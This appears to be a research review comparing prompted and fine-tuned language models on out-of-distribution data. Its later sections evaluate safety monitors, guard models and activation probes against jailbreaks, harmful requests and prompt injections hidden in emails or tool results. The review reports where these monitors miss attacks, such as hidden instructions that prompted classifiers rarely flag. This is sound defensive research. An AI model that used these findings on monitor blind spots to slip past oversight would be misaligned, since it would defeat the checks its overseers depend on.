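In many experiments, prompted models have lost less accuracy than fine-tuned ones when tested on a new dataset instead of a familiar one. But fine-tuned models usually start from a higher score, so they can lose more and still do as well on the new data. In the largest comparison, the best models of each kind did equally well on the new data. In experiments that used the same model both ways, prompting worked better on some tasks and fine-tuning on others. Most of this evidence comes from general language tasks, where researchers first compared the two methods at scale.

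### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets of questions about a text. The familiar dataset was SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. The texts in the 15 new ones included Amazon reviews, news articles, film plots, medical papers and school science textbooks. The score was F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

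Some models had a new output layer and were fine-tuned on SQuAD to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Others were fine-tuned to write the answer as text without a new layer, which the paper calls prompt fine-tuning. A third group used few-shot prompting (also called in-context learning), with SQuAD examples in the prompt. Zero-shot models were given only the passage and the question.

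The fully fine-tuned models followed one trend between SQuAD score and score on the new datasets, whatever their size or architecture, much as image classifiers had. The zero-shot and in-context models did much better on the new datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. However, few prompted models could match the SQuAD scores of the best fine-tuned ones. The top fine-tuned model beat the top in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the new data.

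Fine-tuning on more examples made GPT models more specialised. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of examples from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell. LoRA and similar methods were about as robust as full fine-tuning, and two training methods designed for robustness did not help.

The advantage of prompting also depended on the dataset. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results, zero-shot and in-context models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones, except for two large models. On new Wikipedia passages, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so prompting could not reduce the loss by much.

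Another reason to discount the zero-shot result is that the models had not trained on SQuAD. Shi and colleagues showed that an in-distribution test that doesn't match a model's training data can inflate effective robustness.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Early comparisons often tested a very large prompted model against a small fine-tuned one, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) against RoBERTa-large (350 million). In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that such comparisons can't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of model size. They also noted that Awadalla and colleagues had not scaled their fine-tuned models beyond 1.5 billion parameters.

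They therefore took seven of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and both prompted and fine-tuned each one with 16 labelled examples. They repeated this with ten different samples of examples. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with examples from either the RTE or the MNLI dataset. The new data was HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The lawyer saw the doctor" does not follow from "The doctor saw the lawyer", even though both sentences use the same words.

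The table shows how many points fine-tuning gained or lost on HANS relative to in-context learning with the same model.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Comparing models of different sizes would have led to a different conclusion. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points, but the bottom row of the table shows why this isn't strong evidence for prompting. Pythia, another family of open models, also did better on HANS with fine-tuning at most sizes.

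Fine-tuning's large gains in the middle rows are less impressive than they look, because the prompted models could barely do the task. With MNLI examples, most of them scored close to what always giving the more common answer would score. OPT models were not trained to follow instructions, so a current prompted model would be much harder to beat.

The results also depend on which checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) one keeps from fine-tuning. The table uses the checkpoint that did best on familiar data. When Mosbach and colleagues kept the one that did best on HANS, smaller models generalised well too. That meant choosing a model by its test score, but an operator could avoid this by using a little separate data to choose. In one experiment with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 labelled examples from the new dataset were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones.

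In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied whether models that need fewer examples to reach a given ID accuracy also do better on new data. Zero-shot prompting is the extreme case because it needs no examples. They changed one factor at a time and compared models at equal ID accuracy across 14 datasets. Fine-tuning through a prompt needed fewer examples than fine-tuning a new output layer and was also more robust on average. This advantage disappeared by about 1,000 training examples for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and by about 130 for judging sentiment.

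Other ways of reducing the need for examples gave mixed results. Larger models needed fewer examples on every task but were more robust on average only for sentiment. Even for sentiment, larger models trained on single sentences from film reviews scored higher on similar sentences but no better on whole reviews, because size did not help them with longer texts.

These papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Awadalla and colleagues compare models with the same ID score, while Mosbach and colleagues compare models of the same size given the same examples. Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on both familiar and new data and still reduce effective robustness, if the gain on new data is smaller than the trend predicts. That may be why extra examples looked harmful in the first paper and helped the larger models in the second. The one real disagreement is about zero-shot models.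 Liu and colleagues found them on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning, so the zero-shot advantage in question answering did not carry over to their tasks.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The models in those experiments are several generations old, and matching them by size doesn't rule out that their pretraining data included the "new" test data. Two recent experiments avoid this overlap by using invented data, but their results differ.

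*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts with putting the facts in its prompt. One dataset paired fictional celebrities with descriptions, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model almost never picked the right name from the description after fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, but it almost always did with the same sentences in its prompt. Prompting also did clearly better on syllogisms with nonsense words (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp). It gained very little on a harder test, where the training data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

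Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by expanding its training data. They put the original data in a model's prompt and had it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting, and in many cases better.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. They gave 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the same example strings either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether each model assigned valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same grammar. On other grammars the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new grammar was close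 to the old one.

Ghosh and colleagues blame some of the earlier disagreement on poor fine-tuning. They allowed up to 50 passes over the data and used the best result for each method, whereas Awadalla and colleagues trained for only two to five passes. Ghosh and colleagues found, as Mosbach and colleagues had, that fine-tuning generalised better on MNLI, but also found signs that MNLI was in the pretraining data.

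The second experiment is the better guide to monitors, because a monitor's work is more like telling valid strings from invalid ones than like recalling a celebrity's name. But neither experiment tests written criteria, on which most prompted monitors depend. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer. It studies language models that grade text on criteria such as readability and factuality, and it compares a 70-billion-parameter model, Latxa, before and after fine-tuning on data from another domain. Fine-tuning slightly improved Latxa's grading of style, such as conciseness, but made it worse on most other criteria, including factuality. Size can't explain the difference, because the same model was tested both times. The paper recommends prompting a large model over fine-tuning when the only available training data comes from another domain.

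The better method also depends on how much labelled data is available. In an experiment in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. More training data kept improving the fine-tuned model, but the prompted model's performance dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples. Fine-tuning therefore offers little to a team with only a handful of labelled cases, but it can use tens of thousands of them, which is more than a prompt can use.

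Many operators must choose between a large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one that costs much less to run, which is the unequal comparison that Mosbach and colleagues criticised. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) makes that comparison. Most of the prompted models equalled or beat a small fine-tuned model at judging sentiment, but the small model beat most of them at sorting texts by genre or topic. The genre and topic tasks use fixed labels with their own guidelines, which annotators had followed when labelling the training data.

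*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) gives an extreme example from the classification of terrorist attacks. For bombings, prompted Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95, against 0.96 for the best fine-tuned model. For the category "Unknown", three prompted models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while two fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. Only the labelled examples showed what the human coders meant by "Unknown". A vague category in a safety policy, such as "borderline", could cause the same problem, though a clearer definition in the prompt might partly fix it.

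### How fine-tuning can reduce robustness

One explanation is that labelled examples teach shortcuts. In SNLI, the word "cat" is more common in sentence pairs labelled as contradictions. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can't learn this quirk if it never sees "cat" in training. Similarly, according to *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts scored 95–99% on familiar data and far worse on new data because they had learned surface patterns. But more examples don't always strengthen a shortcut. In experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, the larger OPT models improved on HANS with more training data, while the smallest ones improved only on familiar data.

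Fine-tuning can also damage useful features that the model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the classifier head. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy in-distribution (85% against 83%) but lower average accuracy out-of-distribution (59% against 66%).

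A tiny invented monitor shows how this happens. Let *x*₁ be the amount of harmful content in English and *x*₂ the amount in Swahili. Pretraining has produced one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, which treats the languages alike because *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by *v*, which starts at 0:

score = *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)

The correct score is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and all the training examples are in English, so *x*₂ is always 0.

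- Linear probing changes only *v*, which rises to 2. The score is then correct in both languages.
- Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together. With very small training steps, *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when *vb*₁ = 2. This gives *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60. The gradient for *b*₂ is proportional to *x*₂, so *b*₂ stays at 1.

After full fine-tuning, a harmful English text with *x*₁ = 1 correctly scores 2, but an equally harmful Swahili text scores only 1.25, so a monitor with a threshold of 1.5 misses it. Stopping training early doesn't help, because *v* never exceeds 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for networks with two linear layers, assuming good pretrained features and a large shift. When the pretrained features were weaker, or the new images closely resembled the old, full fine-tuning could beat linear probing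 on the new data as well as the old.

A third explanation is that training on a narrow task weakens general abilities that a zero-shot model would use. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured this with CLIP in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

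Fine-tuning can also reduce the accuracy of prompted models, because most have been fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested models on medical calculations without giving them examples. The versions without instruction tuning did better than the instruction-tuned ones in most categories.

### Remedies and their record on language models

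In the invented monitor, training the head first solves the problem because the error is zero once *v* = 2, so full fine-tuning then changes nothing. On the ten image datasets of Kumar and colleagues, this two-step method beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on new data.

The gains on text are much smaller. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) trained a language model on Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model raised average accuracy on the new datasets by 0.7 points, less than the usual variation between training runs. LoRA raised it by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews by 2.6. Linear probing alone was 6.5 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on the new datasets, the reverse of the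 image result. Feature distortion therefore seems to explain less about language models than about image classifiers, at least on this task.

It is also possible, and simpler, to fine-tune a language model without adding a new head. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to answer a prompt with one of a few words. On sentiment datasets it wasn't trained on, this model was on average 2 points more accurate than a model with a new head, and 1.3 points more accurate than one whose head had been trained first. Monitors that answer "1" or "0" already work this way.

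Weight averaging aims to recover lost zero-shot ability. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes each new weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is the share of the fine-tuned weights. With α = 0.5, Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted datasets, better on both than either the original or the fine-tuned model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run. Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Fine-tuning with two different learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

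Averaging helps only if the original model can already do the task to some extent. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found no benefit on photographs from wildlife cameras, which CLIP classifies poorly without further training. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.2 points on the same collection, so the method's limits are still unclear. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), averaging raised one score on held-out birds from 71.6% to 82.3% without lowering the corresponding score on the training birds.

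Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied weight averaging to Gemma and Qwen models, but it mixed early and late fine-tuning checkpoints to improve the models' answers to mathematics problems.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to monitoring in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They fine-tuned reward models, which score replies for qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels that a 1-billion-parameter model had produced for HelpSteer3, a dataset of preferences between replies. The table shows how many points more accurate the larger model was than the smaller one on HelpSteer3 and on two new datasets.

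| Method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| LoRA with fewer trainable weights | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Weight averaging | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Penalty for changing weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty for changing activations | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every alternative improved on ordinary LoRA on both new datasets, though weight averaging helped less than either penalty. The method in the last row, which Le and colleagues propose, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training. It adds a penalty to the loss equal to a small constant times the squared distance between the two models' activations on each reply. This made training about 14% slower in one run but required no extra computation when using the model. The method did not work in every case. A Qwen model trained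 on HelpSteer3 with the same penalty was 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the smaller model that had supplied its labels.

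## How do harmful-content classifiers perform on datasets they were not trained on?

Classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, jailbreaks or harmful requests usually do worse on datasets they were not trained on. Their accuracy falls by anywhere from about one point to more than fifty. Prompted models beat trained ones in some of these tests, though the two kinds seldom share a base model. The proportion of harmful examples also differs between datasets, which can change accuracy even if a classifier recognises harm equally well in each.

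### Toxic comments in the BOSS benchmark

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models on harmful content. Its benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks, including labeling online comments as toxic or not. Each task has one dataset for training and three others for testing. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison has problems that many newer ones share.

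Yuan and colleagues thought earlier robustness tests were too easy because the "new" data was often much like the training data. Researchers often trained a model on one set of film reviews and tested it on another. Yuan and colleagues chose their toxicity datasets in three steps.

1. They picked Civil Comments, a large set of public comments, for training. It was the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples of each class, and it covers six subtypes of toxicity.
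2. They measured how similar each candidate was to Civil Comments by comparing the average embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning) of the two datasets. They dropped two candidates for being too similar, and allowed only one dataset from Twitter.
3. They fine-tuned a T5-large model on Civil Comments, tested it on the remaining candidates, and gave priority to those on which it did worst.

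Two of the three remaining datasets were Implicit Hate, a set of 21,480 tweets in which the hatred is often indirect, and ToxiGen, which has 940 test statements that GPT-3 wrote about minority groups. Yuan and colleagues made the third, AdvCivil, which has 823 examples. They used an automated attack to add typos and distracting sentences to texts from Civil Comments, and three annotators then removed the examples that no longer made sense or fitted their label.

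The third step makes the benchmark harder, but it also biases any comparison with prompted models against fine-tuned ones. T5-large scored 87% on Civil Comments. It averaged 63% on the three datasets that entered the benchmark and 79% on the four that did not. BOSS therefore measures how much fine-tuned models lose on datasets chosen partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, while no datasets were chosen because prompted models did badly.

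Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length, the number of examples and the number of trainable weights to study how in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are related. The OOD score rose linearly with the ID score for sentiment, for recognising names, and for two of the three toxicity datasets. For question answering, it rose slowly at first and then quickly as the ID score increased. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell and then rose in a V shape.

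AdvCivil fitted none of these. The results formed two lines, and on both, models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models increasingly relied on surface features of Civil Comments, which the attack removed. Sanyal and colleagues showed that such a reversal is possible in theory for classifiers that memorise wrong labels. But a simpler explanation also fits the scores.

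### Scores that a constant answer would get

The table shows accuracy on the four toxicity datasets, as reported in the first version of the paper. The fine-tuned model was trained on Civil Comments. LLaMA-7B had examples from Civil Comments in its prompt, and the other prompted models had only instructions.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 86.3% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 70.6% |
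| gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted | 76.1% | 80.6% | 52.7% | 72.8% |
| T5-3B, prompted | 21.0% | 75.9% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| T0-3B, prompted | 10.6% | 80.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples | 89.7% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 59.7% |

On the three new datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 68.7% and the fine-tuned T5-3B averaged 64.8%. Based on results like these across all five tasks, Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models work better on familiar data and large prompted models work better on new data.

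The last two rows are odd, however. T0-3B is right about one Civil Comments text in ten, which is far worse than guessing, but about four AdvCivil texts in five. LLaMA shows almost exactly the opposite pattern. If a share π of the texts is toxic, a model that always answers "toxic" has an accuracy of π and one that always answers "not toxic" has an accuracy of 1 − π, so their accuracies add up to 100%. The scores of T0-3B and LLaMA add up to between 100% and 104% on all four datasets.

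T0-3B appears to have labeled nearly every text toxic, and LLaMA almost none. If so, about 10% of the texts are toxic in Civil Comments, 80% in AdvCivil, and around 40% in Implicit Hate and ToxiGen. These shares are estimates because the paper doesn't report them. The paper describes balancing the classes by discarding surplus examples, but this probably applied only to the training data, because both models would have scored about 50% on balanced test sets.

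Such different shares can produce a falling line without any learning. Suppose that a model flags a share *q* of all texts at random. Its accuracy would be

Civil Comments: 0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

AdvCivil: 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*

As *q* falls from 1 to 0, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% on Civil Comments and drops from 80% to 20% on AdvCivil. The axes of Yuan and colleagues' plot cover the same ranges as this calculation. They began testing their models before the first training step, so some of their points probably come from models that were still close to guessing.

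The effect persists after a model has learned something. The two invented classifiers below treat both datasets the same way, so the typos in AdvCivil do not affect them.

| Classifier | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts passed | Accuracy, Civil Comments | Accuracy, AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 87% | 66% |

Classifier B flags content less readily, so it gains 7 points of accuracy on a mostly harmless dataset and loses 14 on a mostly toxic one. Someone who saw only the accuracies might conclude that B had learned shortcuts.

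Shortcuts may still play a part. The fine-tuned T5-3B did recognise toxicity in the altered comments, since a random guesser that matched its score on Civil Comments would get only about 23% on AdvCivil. But it may have recognised less than it did before the attack. Telling the two explanations apart would require the recall and false positive rate on each dataset. Training on slightly perturbed inputs, one of the robustness methods that Yuan and colleagues tried, raised accuracy on AdvCivil by 6 points and lowered it on the other three datasets by 1 to 2. This may have taught the model to ignore typos, or just made it flag more text.

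Class balance also weakens the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. The prompted model's lead on new data comes entirely from AdvCivil. Without that dataset, the fine-tuned model leads 66.9% to 62.7%. On AdvCivil, gpt-3.5-turbo did no better than T0-3B, which apparently gave the same answer almost every time. The fine-tuned model's win on Implicit Hate is no more impressive, because LLaMA scored slightly higher by flagging almost nothing. ToxiGen is the only dataset where both models did clearly better than a constant answer would, and the prompted model's lead there is 2.1 points, or about 20 texts.

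The two models also differ in size and training. T5-3B is the only model in the table tested both ways, and it did much better on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen after fine-tuning than with a prompt alone. But T5-3B could hardly do the task from instructions, so this result is weak evidence about current prompted classifiers. The toxicity results in BOSS therefore don't show whether prompted or fine-tuned classifiers are more robust. Yuan and colleagues add that nobody knows which of these public datasets the large models had already seen in pretraining.

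### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer with many datasets can measure the loss more systematically by leaving each one out of training in turn and testing on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. The harmless prompts come from sources such as office email and general instructions.

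The classifier was a linear probe on a language model's activations. In the standard test, the paper split all the prompts at random, so every dataset appeared in both the training and test data. In the stricter test, the paper trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. It counted two very similar password datasets as one, which made 17 rounds. The table shows AUROC for probes on four models.

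| Underlying model | Random split | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On a random split, all four probes score almost perfectly, and the Llama probe scores lowest. On datasets left out of training, the Llama probe scores much higher than both Qwen probes. The differences on the random split are too small to show which probe will still perform well on new datasets.

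Class balance also matters here because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe can often predict a prompt's label by identifying its source dataset. A second classifier, trained on the same Llama activations to identify the source dataset, was right 89% of the time. The probe loses this advantage on datasets left out of training.

Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so these one-sided datasets do not account for all of the loss. The loss varied greatly, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one evenly balanced set of attacks but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another mixed set.

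When a dataset contains only malicious examples, accuracy on it equals recall. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe had a recall of 91% on AdvBench but 43% on HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the results of an agent's tools, the Llama probe caught 99% and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. An average over datasets would therefore be a poor guide to performance on a new one.

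Leaving out a whole dataset can still be too lenient a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When the paper left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe caught 45% of their requests, down from 71%. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the prompt injections, lowered accuracy on them by only about a point compared with leaving out one at a time.

The evidence that shortcuts explain all of this loss is mixed. The paper broke the Llama activations down into more interpretable features and examined the 50 with the most weight in a classifier. For 14 of them, the weight shrank by more than half or changed sign when a particular dataset was left out. But removing all 14 barely changed average AUROC on the mixed datasets, presumably because other features carried the same information. The paper therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the loss.

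Classifiers that rely on individual words can fail even more severely. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained several simple classifiers on word and character frequencies to detect jailbreaks. On a random split of nine sources, the best one scored within one F1 point of a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, every word-based classifier had an F1 below 0.43.

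These test prompts were 97% attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 0.98. The low scores mean that the classifiers missed most of the attacks. They labeled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence. The attacks used words that were missing from the training data, and the classifiers gave such words almost no weight. Confident errors are a problem for systems, such as Google's, in which a classifier that needs little compute passes uncertain cases to a better one. In the system that Majhi and colleagues built, sending a fifth of the new prompts to a small neural network raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, because the first classifier had labeled most attacks harmless and not passed them on.

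### A prompted model and a probe on the same model

*When Benchmarks Lie* also compares two classifiers that use the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B. One prompts the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the other is the probe on the model's activations, which was not trained on the dataset used to test it. The paper set the probe's threshold so that both classifiers flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks each caught.

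| Type of prompt | Prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and other content | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 31.8% | 63.4% |

The prompted model was better at recognising obviously harmful requests. It did very badly on hidden instructions, which often look harmless. For example, most people would see nothing unsafe in an email that asks its reader to forward some files. The probe had an advantage here because its training data still included other datasets of hidden instructions, and it had learned from their labels to treat such instructions as malicious.

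Part of the prompted model's failure therefore came from its instructions, and the paper tested how much improving them would help. These results come from a smaller sample of about 10,000 prompts.

| Classifier | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Prompt that names this kind of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
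| Prompt that assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Naming the attack in the prompt doubled recall and reduced false alarms. The security analyst prompt caught nearly every attack but flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The probe was 22 points ahead of the best prompt at about the same false-alarm rate. A fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason first, failed because the model ran out of space before answering.

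A prompted classifier's score on a new dataset therefore depends heavily on whether its prompt describes the harm in that dataset. This can be an advantage, since an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but only after learning of the new harm. The size of the gap may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might need less help to recognise a hidden instruction.

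Fine-tuned guard models showed a similar dependence on definitions. Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned from a model of the same family and size, caught 97% of the harmful requests, while the probe caught 64% at the same false positive rate of 3%. But Llama Guard 3 caught only 27% of the instructions hidden in emails and similar content, while the probe caught 60%. Of two smaller models that their developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injections, one caught none of the harmful requests and 8% of the hidden instructions, and the other caught almost every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Some of these misses are failures to generalise and others occur because a model was never meant to detect that kind of prompt, but a score on a new dataset doesn't distinguish between the two.

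### Fine-tuning a guard model further

In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the base model fixed. They tested the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 before and after LoRA fine-tuning on WildGuardMix, a set of 86,800 training prompts that includes many disguised requests. The two datasets not used for fine-tuning were ToxicChat, which contains real prompts to a chatbot, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which covers eight categories such as hate speech and self-harm. The table shows F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

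| Test set | Version | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (familiar) | Original | 68.4% | 11.6% | 78.8% |
| | Fine-tuned further | 85.0% | 5.8% | 89.9% |
| ToxicChat | Original | 55.5% | 15.2% | 60.7% |
| | Fine-tuned further | 86.7% | 6.3% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | Original | 79.9% | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| | Fine-tuned further | 92.9% | 32.7% | 74.5% |

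After training on a different dataset, the model caught far more of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat than before and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. This is clear evidence that fine-tuning on one dataset doesn't always make a classifier worse on others.

The result on OpenAI's data is harder to interpret. F1 rose by only 0.9 points and accuracy didn't improve, while the false positive rate rose from 26.8% to 32.7%. But recall rose by 13 points, more than twice as much. The accuracy figures imply that about 31% of the prompts in this dataset are harmful, so the extra false positives cancel out the extra detections. If half the prompts were harmful, accuracy would have risen from 76.6% to 80.1%. The model may have become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may just flag more prompts of both kinds. AUROC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, would show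 which.

Both versions flag more than a quarter of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, which an operator would probably not accept. Fine-tuning on ToxicChat itself helped more with false alarms than with recall. When Liu and colleagues did this with the same guard model, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, and its recall was 80.9%, somewhat lower than after training on WildGuardMix.

The "original" model in this experiment was a guard model that Meta had already fine-tuned on safety data. The experiment therefore compares more fine-tuning with less, and does not show how well a general model with a good prompt would have performed.

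The paper mainly studies probes for diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing one word after another. Probes trained on WildGuardMix matched the further fine-tuned Llama Guard on familiar data but did worse than it on new data. The figures are F1 scores, with the probes applied to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Classifier | WildGuardMix (familiar) | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation |
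|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 87.6% | 67.8% | 63.9% |
| Two-stage probe | 89.3% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned further | 89.9% | 80.4% | 74.5% |

The two-stage probe uses a linear probe for easy cases and a larger probe for prompts on which the linear one is uncertain. It was within a point of Llama Guard on familiar data but 4 to 5 points behind on the new datasets, even though Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a sample of the new data. The base models differ, so part of the gap may come from LLaDA's internal representations. Llama Guard also benefited from Meta's safety training. The probes need much less compute, using fewer than a million parameters on average, compared with more than a billion for Llama Guard.

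### Guard models on newly written prompts

Public datasets are also a weak test because developers may have trained their guard models on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) therefore tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 previously unpublished ones, which were less openly harmful. Every model for which the paper compares the two sets did worse on the unpublished prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the unpublished ones.

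In the new set, 135 of the 145 prompts are harmful, compared with roughly three in five in the public set. A guard model that passes almost everything will therefore be less accurate on the new set, even if it flags harmful and harmless prompts at the same rates in both.

The paper's figures allow a rough correction. Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. With these rates, its expected accuracy on the new set would be

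(135/145) × 21.8% + (10/145) × 97.3% ≈ 27%

It actually scored 24.8%, so most of its apparent 26-point fall comes from the mix of prompts. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for four other models.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected on new prompts from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 83% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 79% |
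| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |

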